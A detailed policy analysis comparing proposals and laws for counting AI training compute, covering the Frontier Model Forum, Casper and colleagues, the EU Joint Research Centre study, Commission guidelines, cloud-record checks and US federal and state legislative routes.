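If every regulator accepted the same counting method, developers would not have to choose between a broad total and a narrow one. Three groups have published proposals detailed enough to apply: an industry association, researchers from universities and a non-profit organisation, and outside experts writing for the European Commission's research service. They disagree mainly about what the total should measure. The industry association and the outside experts treat compute as a sign of what the finished model can do, so they leave out operations that did not shape it. The university and non-profit researchers want to count nearly all the compute a developer used on the project, because developers could move compute into any activity that was exempt.

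### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

*Measuring Training Compute*, a May 2024 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, makes seven recommendations. The Forum would count every numerical operation equally, whether integer or floating-point and at any precision, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability.

Developers could use either the architectural formula or a hardware calculation. The Forum considers the formula more precise and often preferable, but would let companies start with the hardware calculation to identify models that need closer attention. The calculation multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed and leaves out utilisation, so it gives an upper limit. For chips that run at 40 percent of their peak, this limit is two and a half times the true total. The limit can show that a model is safely below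 a threshold, but a developer that reported it as a final figure would overstate its compute.

The Forum leaves out activation recomputation because the repeated operations save memory but do not make the model more capable. It also leaves out versions and branches that a developer trained and then discarded, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Developers may ignore small parts of the calculation, such as normalisation layers or the routing networks in a mixture-of-experts model, if the omissions together change the total by less than 5 percent.

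Two networks count as one model only if the developer has trained them together, at least in part. If a company joins an image network to a language network and then trains the combination, it adds up all the compute. If it runs a chat model alongside a separately trained safety filter, it counts the compute for each separately. A service might also send each question to one of two separately trained models that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each model would stay below the EU threshold, although together they took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

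Developers often make many variants of one base model, so the Forum's remaining recommendation is to require a report only on the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer could judge which is best from benchmarks or its own overall evaluation. This would avoid a lot of repeated testing, but the most capable variant overall may not be the most dangerous. A version fine-tuned for virology could score lower on general tests and never appear in a report.

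The brief has no rule for synthetic data, distillation, rollouts or reward models. The omission mattered less in early 2024, when post-training took little compute. Under the Forum's recommendations, the total for the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model could range from 7.2 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^26 operations, depending on how the developer treats rollouts and synthetic data, so the recommendations would not settle whether the model crosses the American threshold.

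### The seven principles of Casper and colleagues

Casper and colleagues, who work at MIT, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much broader count in 2025. Their seven principles are:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that a developer spends on a project, including those of preparing data, training teacher models and exploring branches that it later abandons.
2. Leave out the cost of producing open resources that the developer obtained free from others.
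3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or testing for national-security risks, provided it does not also improve the model's capabilities.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where precise figures are not practically available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the duties.
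7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

One proposal treats companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which would stop two firms from agreeing to split a training run. Its count covers data preparation, training, testing and the software around a model, but not staff or hardware purchases.

DeepSeek-V3 is their main example of a misleadingly low figure. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of training R1, the reasoning model whose outputs it used to improve V3. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, which complicates the example. Adding all of R1's compute to V3's would count the same pre-training twice, so a rule that counts the compute used to train teacher models must also prevent double counting.

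Open resources are exempt partly because developers often can't trace the compute behind a public dataset or model, and partly because anyone else could use the same resource. For paid services, a developer could estimate the compute from the price. At roughly $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, a $1 million bill for synthetic text would correspond to about 10^24 FLOP. The true figure would probably be lower, since the price includes the seller's profit and chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models.

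The exemption for safety work is harder to defend. Erben and colleagues advise against it because the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the problem and would require developers to justify each exemption in the itemised report. But fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests usually takes very little compute, so the exemption would rarely change a model's status and could cause many disputes over what counts as safety work.

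Separate thresholds for cost and compute would catch developers that reduce one by increasing the other. Paying people to write data takes no compute but costs more than generating it by machine, which takes a lot of compute. Erben and colleagues see little benefit in a cost threshold, because the price of computation falls every year and nobody has agreed which expenses to include. The choice of expenses can greatly change the total. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the model Thomson's final training run at under $450,000 and that of the whole development programme, including staff and earlier experiments, at about $40 million.

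Casper and colleagues accept the Forum's view that developers may use practical approximations, but they reject four of its other positions:

- **Choice of method.** They think letting developers choose a calculation to suit the context would create a loophole. Llama 3.2 1B supports this objection, since the two usual methods give totals for it that differ by a factor of ten.
- **Joint training.** Counting only networks that the developer trained together would let a company build one product from several smaller models. Erben and colleagues reply that a group of models rarely has abilities that none of its members has, so adding up their compute would exaggerate the group's capability.
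- **Discarded branches.** A developer that trains ten versions with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and keeps the best has benefited from all ten. The Forum would count 2 × 10^24 and Casper and colleagues 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Neither figure describes the chosen model well, because picking the best of ten adds some capability but much less than training one model with ten times the compute.
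- **Recomputation.** This objection is the weakest. Repeating the whole forward pass once accounts for a quarter of the operations on the hardware counters, which limits how much a developer could hide by exaggerating it. Counting recomputation would also give identical models different totals.

### The Joint Research Centre study

In their study, Erben and colleagues start by assuming that compute counts, then test each activity against two criteria. The developer includes an activity if its computation either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

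AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the question about the model's state matters. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move, so a count limited to parameter updates would leave out more than 99 percent of the compute. The study counts the search because it depended on what the network had learned so far. Rollouts meet the same criterion because the model generates them from its current parameters.

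Reusable material fails the test, so the study leaves out ordinary synthetic data, which a developer can store and use to train other models. Erben and colleagues add that regulators could not easily tell synthetic text from human writing or work out which model produced it. They also want a company that generates data to have the same compute total as one that buys it. However, they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute, and the Commission followed the recital.

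In distillation, the study counts the compute used to run a teacher that guides a particular student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If two networks train each other, it counts both in full. Guiding a particular student can be hard to distinguish from producing reusable data, because a developer can store the probabilities a teacher assigns to each possible next word in a fixed text and use them for other students. The case for counting the teacher's compute is clearer in on-policy distillation, where the teacher assesses text that the student has just written.

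*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of training. For each token, it sums the compute for one training update of the student, two further forward passes by the student and one forward pass by the teacher. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, the total is 6 + 4 + 20 = 30 FLOP per student parameter, two thirds of which comes from running the teacher.

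The advice on combined models is less consistent. For merged models with a common base, Erben and colleagues count the base once and add the separate training of each version. But for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, they would count only the largest contributor. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute, and that regulators might then need to add up the training compute of all the models.

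#### Averaging two estimates

Erben and colleagues would require every provider to estimate its total training compute by both the architectural and hardware methods, then report an average. In 23 pairs of published estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study's main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product), but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. For estimates of 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, so the model crosses the EU threshold only under the geometric mean.

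An average also works poorly when one estimate is wrong. For Llama 3.2 1B, the geometric mean of the two main estimates is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times the architectural estimate, which is probably more accurate. Requiring both estimates is still useful because a large gap between them gives the regulator a reason to ask why they differ.

Under the study's proposal, providers would also not have to track techniques that together use less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. Providers could apparently leave this compute out of the reported figure too. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could then appear just below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues consider the margin acceptable because thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences, but that does not help a regulator decide a close case. The Forum's 5 percent allowance would affect far fewer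 models.

#### Adjusting the threshold

Regulators have reason to lower a compute threshold over time as algorithms improve. But they also have reason to raise it, because their staff is limited and society may learn to manage risks that once seemed serious. To resolve this, Erben and colleagues propose that the threshold cover the most compute-intensive models at any given time, whatever their absolute capability. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but the Commission has kept it at 10^25.

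Under their framework, the regulator decides how many models it can assess, forecasts the growth of training compute until the next review and sets the threshold accordingly. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months must allow for compute to roughly double. After each round of assessments, the regulator would raise the threshold if the models consistently posed little risk. Published forecasts of future thresholds would help developers plan.

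An automatic rule could set the threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would be simple, but it would make planning harder for developers and give the leading company a reason to disclose its compute strategically. Erben and colleagues prefer a permanent expert body that monitors the evidence continuously, with reviews about twice a year. They would rarely lower the threshold, because the Commission can designate models below it individually. State regulators have no such power, so the advice on lowering the threshold would not transfer easily to California, New York or Illinois.

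### What the Commission adopted

The next table compares the proposals with the European Commission's guidelines. An asterisk marks an interpretation.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | No rule | Count, except open data from others | Leave out reusable data | Count private data, including discarded samples; leave out public data |
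| Distillation | No rule | Count training and running the teacher, unless it is an open resource from others | Count running a teacher that guides a particular student; normally leave out its training | Leave out training the teacher; count running it if the outputs are private* |
| Failed runs | Leave out | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Recomputation | Leave out | Count | No explicit rule; the architectural formula leaves it out | Leave out |
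| Precision | Count all formats equally, including integers | No rule | Count all formats equally | Count floating-point formats equally; integers unclear |
| Uncertainty | Omissions of up to 5 percent | Documented estimates, with margins that regulators could set | Average of two methods; minor techniques below 20 percent need no detailed tracking | Any suitable method accurate to within 30 percent |

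The Commission's choices on recomputation, failed runs and precision are closest to the Forum's. It agrees with Erben and colleagues that the training of teacher and reward models should not count. It did not adopt the requirement for two estimates or the average. Its treatment of private synthetic data is closer to that of Casper and colleagues, but it did not adopt their suggestion that regulators count a developer's own recent open releases.

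These similarities do not show where the Commission got each rule. The experts behind the Joint Research Centre's studies commented on the guidelines during the consultation, but their study does not represent the Commission's position.

### Checking developers' figures against cloud records

All of these methods rely on information from the developer. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates, one based on chip-hours and the other on token count, with each other and with the electricity used in training. They regard a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as implausible. But a dishonest developer could report half its actual chip-hours and half its actual token count, and the two estimates would still agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can't reliably detect fraud. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers, keeping a register of large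 computing clusters, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

Cloud companies could provide evidence that the developer does not control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large customers and check what those customers tell regulators. A cloud company already has billing data and basic technical information about how customers use its hardware. It could probably use these to work out whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute the job used, without reading the customer's code or data.

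The simplest check is to multiply the number of rented chips by their peak speed and the rental time. If a developer rents 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days, they can perform at most 1.7 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 6.9 × 10^25. The cloud bill alone therefore cannot establish whether the developer crossed the American threshold, but it would rule out a reported total of 3 × 10^26 operations and cast doubt on a total of 10^25.

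Cloud records are much less useful for deciding which operations count. Heim and colleagues find that a cloud company can't currently verify what data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The company may be able to distinguish training from inference, but it would struggle to tell whether the inference served the developer's users, produced rollouts or generated synthetic data, and it would not know which samples the developer kept or later published. The EU total depends on these facts. Secure hardware might eventually let customers prove them without revealing their data, but that needs more research.

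A developer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, so that none sees the total. Many leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do, which makes the cloud records less independent. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so compulsory access would require foreign cooperation or the enforcement of EU law abroad. They suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to support the developer's figures. This would do more to help honest developers near a threshold than to catch dishonest ones.

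### The absence of a technical standard

No standards body appears to have begun a standard on measuring training compute. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the major projects of the two most relevant committees. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI, had 48 standards in development, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, its European counterpart, had 35. None of the listed titles concerns measuring training compute, but the sheet omits minor projects, which could include one that does.

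The closest European project is prEN 18287, a draft on evaluating the environmental impact of AI. It might produce energy data that a regulator could compare with reported compute, but it is not a counting rule. The international committee SC 42 has a project on the efficiency of machine-learning training, ISO/IEC TS 42112. Its stated purpose is to describe what affects efficiency and how developers can improve it. Genorma, a catalogue of standards, lists it as registered as a new project in June 2024.

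The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also appear to have no public project on this subject, though either could be doing unannounced preparatory work.

JTC 21 would have little capacity for a new project. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to speed up standards the Commission had already requested for the AI Act. Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The EU has also used a code of practice, rather than a technical standard, to clarify the duties of general-purpose model providers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes.

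### One shared total or one shared record

Regulators could agree on a single total that every law uses, or on a record that lists a developer's compute by stage, from which each law could add up the entries it counts. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose is close to the second option. Some developers already keep suitable figures. For example, Chen and colleagues report Thomson's compute by stage and separately list the hardware that scored its rollouts.

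The hypothetical model shows how a shared record would work. The table uses the natural reading of each law and gives all amounts in units of 10^25 operations.

| Entry in the record | Amount | State laws | EU guidelines | Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
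| Rollouts | 1.6 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 2.0 | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Training reward models | 0.5 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Activation recomputation | 2.4 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total | | 8.8 | 10.8 | 7.2–10.8 | 8.8 | At least 13.7 |

The last total is a minimum because Casper and colleagues would also count abandoned branches and the model that generated the synthetic data, if the developer trained that model.

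With a single total, developers would have only one figure to defend, and the public could compare models across borders. But adopting a new count would change which models each threshold covers. If the states used the EU count, this model would become a frontier model, although its developer had changed nothing. Legislators would have to decide whether to accept that result or adjust the threshold.

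Some rules also require more than one compute figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. One of those four would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. To enforce both limits, a regulator would need a record of the compute used at each stage, rather than a single total.

The record would need more than a FLOP figure for each stage, because researchers calculate the same stage differently. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 10 for the same method, because it counts generating a rollout separately from the forward pass used to learn from it. *Neural Thickets* gives 14 for PPO, which also trains a network to predict scores. For a model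 with 400 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, these figures give 1.6 × 10^25, 2.0 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers should therefore record the size of each network, the number of tokens it processed only in forward passes, and the number it processed in training updates. A regulator could then apply any of these formulas.

A shared record of training runs is a more realistic starting point than a common total, because regulators can agree on how to describe a training run without first agreeing on whether compute should measure capability or effort. They could also use these records to test a proposed common total on real models before adopting it. The laws would still count compute differently, so a developer could be above one threshold and below another even if both were set at the same number.

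### Trade secrets, gaming and technical change

A detailed record could reveal commercially useful information about how a developer trains its models. A competitor could calculate from the example's entries for rollouts and updates that the developer sampled four tokens for every one it trained on.

Confidential filing would solve much of this problem, because regulators need the detail more than the public does. The public version could give one total or broad ranges. A regulator could also start with aggregated hardware figures, which reveal less about the model. It could then ask for token counts only when a model was near a threshold. Some developers would still object, because confidential files can leak.

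The record is more open to gaming than a broad single total, because every category that a law leaves out gives developers a reason to assign more of their work to it. A company might label a useful training run as an experiment, or claim that private synthetic data came from a batch that failed. Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition encourages designs that comply with its wording but avoid its purpose.

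The best defence against omitted runs is to have developers account for all the compute on the relevant clusters, including research excluded from the count and service to customers. A regulator would then compare the total with cloud or data-centre records. If the chips performed about 2.0 × 10^26 operations and the entries came to 1.4 × 10^26, the developer would have to explain the other 6 × 10^25. An auditor would still need samples of the underlying logs to find a run entered under the wrong label.

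Such a reconciliation would add work, because hardware measurements can't separate tasks that share a chip. Developers could use token counts to divide the work on shared chips and combine very small entries. They would not need to submit a log for every chip. Erben and colleagues consider averages more practical, because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

New training methods could also make the division into stages obsolete. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares ordinary staged training with an approach that continues to use other training data during reinforcement learning. If developers adopt such methods, they may no longer be able to say when pre-training ends and post-training begins. But the paper still calculates compute at the standard rates for training tokens and generated tokens. A record organised by type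 of operation would therefore still work, with the stage name as an optional label.

New techniques would still require new entries. Casper and colleagues propose revising the standards as often as every three months. A large training run commonly lasts two to six months, so a developer could start a run under one set of categories and finish it under another. Regulators could avoid this by applying each revision only to runs that begin after it is published, and by including an entry for compute that does not fit any existing category.

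## Legal routes to a single rule

Governments that want a single rule can align three things: the compute threshold, the wording that determines which operations count toward it, and the method for estimating the total. Most legal routes would align only one or two of these. American states have already converged on the threshold and the wording by copying one another, but none of their laws sets an estimation method.

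| Route | Threshold | Counting words | Method | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation between states | Yes | Yes | No | Three states share a text |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Yes, within the US | Yes, within the US | No | Pending, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act with floor preemption | Federal minimum only | Federal minimum only | No | Summary published, text to follow |
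| Executive action against state laws | No | No | No | No statute behind it |
| California's annual recommendations | Only if the legislature acts | Only if the legislature acts | Only if the legislature acts | First due by 1 January 2027 |
| The European Commission's powers | Within the EU | Through guidelines | Within the EU | No known change in 2026 |
| Mutual recognition of totals | No | No | No | No known agreement |
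| Reference to a shared standard | No | Possibly | Yes | No standard exists |

### Imitation between states

New York's legislature wrote its own definitions, including a dollar-cost test and a clause on distilled models, then replaced them with California's in March 2026. Illinois adopted the same counting sentence a few months later. Its bill built on elements of the two earlier laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

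Utah nearly joined them. Its HB 286, written by a Republican, had the same 10^26 threshold and, like California's law, reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader opposing it.

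Even if one state copies another's counting rule, each state's officials and courts interpret the wording themselves, and a ruling in one state does not bind another. If New York's Department of Financial Services used its rulemaking power to count the operations used to generate synthetic data, the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters would total 1.08 × 10^26 operations in New York but, on the natural reading, 8.8 × 10^25 in California. Its developer would then be a frontier developer in New York but not in California, even though both states' counting rules have the same wording.

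The texts can also diverge, because New York and Illinois repeated California's wording instead of referring to its statute. If California amends that statute, the other two laws stay the same.

### The FRONTIER Act's counting clause

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has argued that his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes close to adopting SB 53's counting rule. It counts compute from the first training run plus any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model".

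| Point | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same |
| Named activities | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Same |
| Other activities | "Other material modifications", undefined | "Other substantial modification", defined by changes in deployment |
| Planned compute | Expressly counts | No express mention |
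| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Power to change the threshold | Legislature | Congress; an Under Secretary of Commerce may raise it |

The drafters probably changed "material" to "substantial" because the bill uses "material modification" for changes to a developer's safety framework, and they needed another term for changes to a model. But they defined the new term by changes in deployment, which suits the bill's transparency reports better than a count of training operations.

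The definition is also circular. It covers changes to "a frontier model", but the counting clause uses it to determine whether a model is a frontier model. For example, a developer might add untrained parameters to a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, then train the larger network with another 2 × 10^25. If this further training is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, its operations count only if it is a substantial modification or falls under the clause's general words. On a strict reading, it can't be a substantial modification, because the starting model was below 10^26. A regulator could reply that "includes" introduces examples and that the larger network "was trained using" all 1.1 × 10^26 operations. That is the better reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by replacing "substantial modification" in the counting clause with "further training".

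Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless it provides otherwise, the order would also cover versions made by quantisation, pruning or merging, and later models trained "in substantial part" on the original model's outputs. A model trained this way could therefore fall under an emergency order even if its own training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. The counting clause names none of these techniques, and a developer could argue that the drafters left them out on purpose, since they listed them in Section 8.

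Even if federal and state rules counted compute identically, their duties would fall on different companies. A start-up that has trained a frontier model, has annual revenue of $40 million and has spent $2 billion on AI development in three years would be a large developer under the bill but not in California. California alone would classify a company as large if it had annual revenue of $600 million and had spent $900 million on AI development over the same period.

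### No federal power to prescribe a method

The bill as introduced does not prescribe an estimation method, and it gives no official an express power to do so. It gives rulemaking powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes these powers as narrow. The Under Secretary could write rules on safety frameworks, on licensing the organisations that verify developers' safety work, on what makes a modification substantial, on the format of reports and on raising the coverage thresholds. The bill includes no general power to write whatever rules the Act needs, and its closest equivalent, a catch-all, covers only the licensing and oversight of verifiers.

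Two of these powers are closely related to the counting rule. The Under Secretary could write criteria for substantial modifications that settle whether techniques such as merging count, but not how to measure them. Those criteria would also decide when a developer must publish a new transparency report, so wording chosen for one purpose could have unwanted effects on the other.

The power over report formats is even weaker. Neither the transparency report nor the registration statement has to include training compute, and a developer files them only after concluding that the law applies to it. The Under Secretary could publish non-binding guidance on how to count, as federal agencies often do without express authority, but a court could reject the guidance's interpretation of the law.

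The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. The Under Secretary would also have to publish each decision and the basis for it, and an increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

### What preemption would do to state counting rules

Section 9(b) of the bill would preempt, or override, state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. State rules for counting training compute mainly determine which developers have those duties, so the rules would lose most of their effect.

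California could argue that its obligations are not "new" under the clause because they took effect before the federal law. This argument would probably fail, because the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause.

The ban covers developers of any "AI model", while the federal duties that would replace the state ones would apply only to frontier models. For example, a state could not require catastrophic-risk reports for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, even though the federal law would impose no duties on a model trained with 9 × 10^25. States therefore could not set a threshold above or below the federal one in the three areas.

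Some state counting rules could survive. The bill preserves state laws on government procurement, so a state could arguably require its suppliers to report compute using a different counting method. California's whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers are not clearly within the three areas. If they survived, SB 53's sentence on counting compute would still determine which employees they protect.

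#### The change to floor preemption

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version uses floor preemption, meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reports that the text was still unpublished ten days later, so the wording of the test for whether a state law is more protective is unknown.

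A federal floor would unify much less than the original clause would. If a state counted synthetic data and the federal law did not, the hypothetical model would be a frontier model in that state but remain outside the federal law. The state's rule would presumably remain in force as more protective, because it covers more models. If a state counted only parameter updates, its rule would be narrower than the federal one, which would presumably override it.

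A law that is stricter in one respect and weaker in another is harder to classify. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while the bill as introduced allows 72 hours. If California also adopted a wider count than the federal law, courts comparing the laws as a whole would have to weigh its slower deadline against the larger number of models it covers. If they compared the laws provision by provision, California might keep its count but lose its deadline, leaving some developers with no deadline under either law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

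#### The bill after the midterm elections

The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of his wider AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

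Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may advance the revised bill without Obernolte. The bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

With Democratic majorities, a floor is more likely to reach a vote than the original clause was, but it may still not become law. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

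### Executive action and the case for preemption

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework.

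Neither document contains a counting rule. If the administration persuaded courts to strike down the three state laws before Congress acted, the United States would have no frontier-model threshold in force, and developers would only have to calculate the EU total. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, disputes the president's authority to eliminate state laws. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state rewrote that law before any court ruled.

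Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one set of rules. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors of the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act gave uniformity as a main reason for the draft. Trump has argued that a clutter of state rules would endanger the American lead over China, and the trade association CCIA estimates that displacing state AI laws in general would bring large savings. A single federal law would also put questions about how to count training compute before one agency and the federal courts, instead of three groups of state officials.

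Opponents object to losing state protections before they know what will replace them. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze on state laws, warning that the industry would use the freeze to attack state measures in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the bill as written would do more harm than good because its preemption clause was so sweeping. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower than the draft's, which would have displaced all state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models.

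The counting rules provide little support for preemption. The three states already use the same threshold and the same counting sentence, and the federal bill would replace that sentence with a slightly worse one. A common interpreter would be useful, but the bill doesn't give that interpreter power over the method. The case for preemption would be stronger if New York and California began to apply their shared wording differently. Preemption may still be justified for other reasons, such as conflicting audit or reporting duties.

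### Powers to revise the existing rules

Legislators and regulators could also revise their existing rules to align them. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. These cover the definition of a frontier model, so they can address the rule for counting compute as well as the threshold. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

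This could bring California closer to a future federal law even without preemption. It could also copy that law's mistakes, such as a definition of modification based on deployment, unless the department found them inconsistent with SB 53's purposes. Any change needs a new statute. An ordinary bill that the governor signed in autumn 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. New York and Illinois would not have to follow, so state rules that had become similar through copying could diverge again after an annual review in one state.

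New York can act faster, because its Department of Financial Services does not have to return to the legislature.

The European Commission has more tools, and they reach different parts of the rule:

- **The threshold.** Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for delegated acts to amend it as technology develops. A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts alone, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block it within three months, or six if either extends the period.
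- **The counting words.** The Commission can revise its guidelines at any time without that procedure. It could start counting a self-published dataset, for example, or state that integer operations count. The revised text would still not bind the courts.
- **The method.** Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on "measurement and calculation methodologies" for the technical documentation that providers keep, which includes training compute.

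The power over methods comes closer than anything else in these laws to an express mandate for a common calculation. It concerns documentation, not the presumption of systemic risk, so a method adopted under it would not automatically apply to the 10^25 test. But the method would probably influence both, because a provider would struggle to defend one total in its documentation and a different one in its notification, at least where both are meant to measure the same activities.

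No one appears to have used these powers to change a counting rule in 2026. The EU threshold is still 10^25, and the Commission's official page still offered the original guidelines in May. California's first recommendations are due within weeks and will be the earliest test of whether any of the annual or periodic reviews leads to a change.

### Mutual recognition of totals

Under mutual recognition, each side would accept something the other has already approved. For training compute, that could mean accepting the other side's total or its checks on the underlying records, two options with very different effects.

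If the EU accepted totals calculated under the American state rules, developers could choose to be assessed under the states' narrower scope. The smaller hypothetical model has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU rules, but only 7 × 10^24 on the natural reading of the state laws. Accepting the lower total would remove the presumption of systemic risk without any change to the model or the EU threshold.

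The larger hypothetical developer would have no reason to submit its EU total in California, because the higher figure would make it a frontier developer. Developers would use recognition only where it lowered their count. To prevent such selective use, both sides would first have to agree on scope, and then recognition would add little.

The EU and the United States could recognise each other's checks while keeping their own counting rules. An auditor in California could confirm how many tokens a model processed, how many chips its developer used and how much synthetic data the developer kept. The Commission could accept those facts and still apply its own rule to them. The EU–US mutual recognition agreement of 1998 is a precedent in trade law. It lets approved bodies on one side certify some products, such as telecommunications equipment, against the other side's rules. The AI Act similarly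 lets foreign bodies assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it has no equivalent provision for the compute totals of general-purpose models.

The American side would also need a party with the authority to make the agreement. The US Constitution bars states from entering treaties and requires Congress's consent for some other agreements with foreign powers. California could still amend its law to accept EU-verified records, or sign a non-binding memorandum with the Commission. SB 53 already lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that a developer may follow instead of California's, and the state could write a similar clause for compute records.

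A federal law would give the EU a single US counterpart, one practical advantage over state legislation. However, the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not provide for recognising foreign compute totals or audits.

### Reference to a shared standard

Both sides could instead refer to a technical standard that defines the calculation. In the United States, Congress or a state legislature could require developers to measure compute according to a specific edition of that standard. Adopting later editions automatically would save time but let a standards body change which companies a law covers. Legislators could avoid that by approving each new edition.

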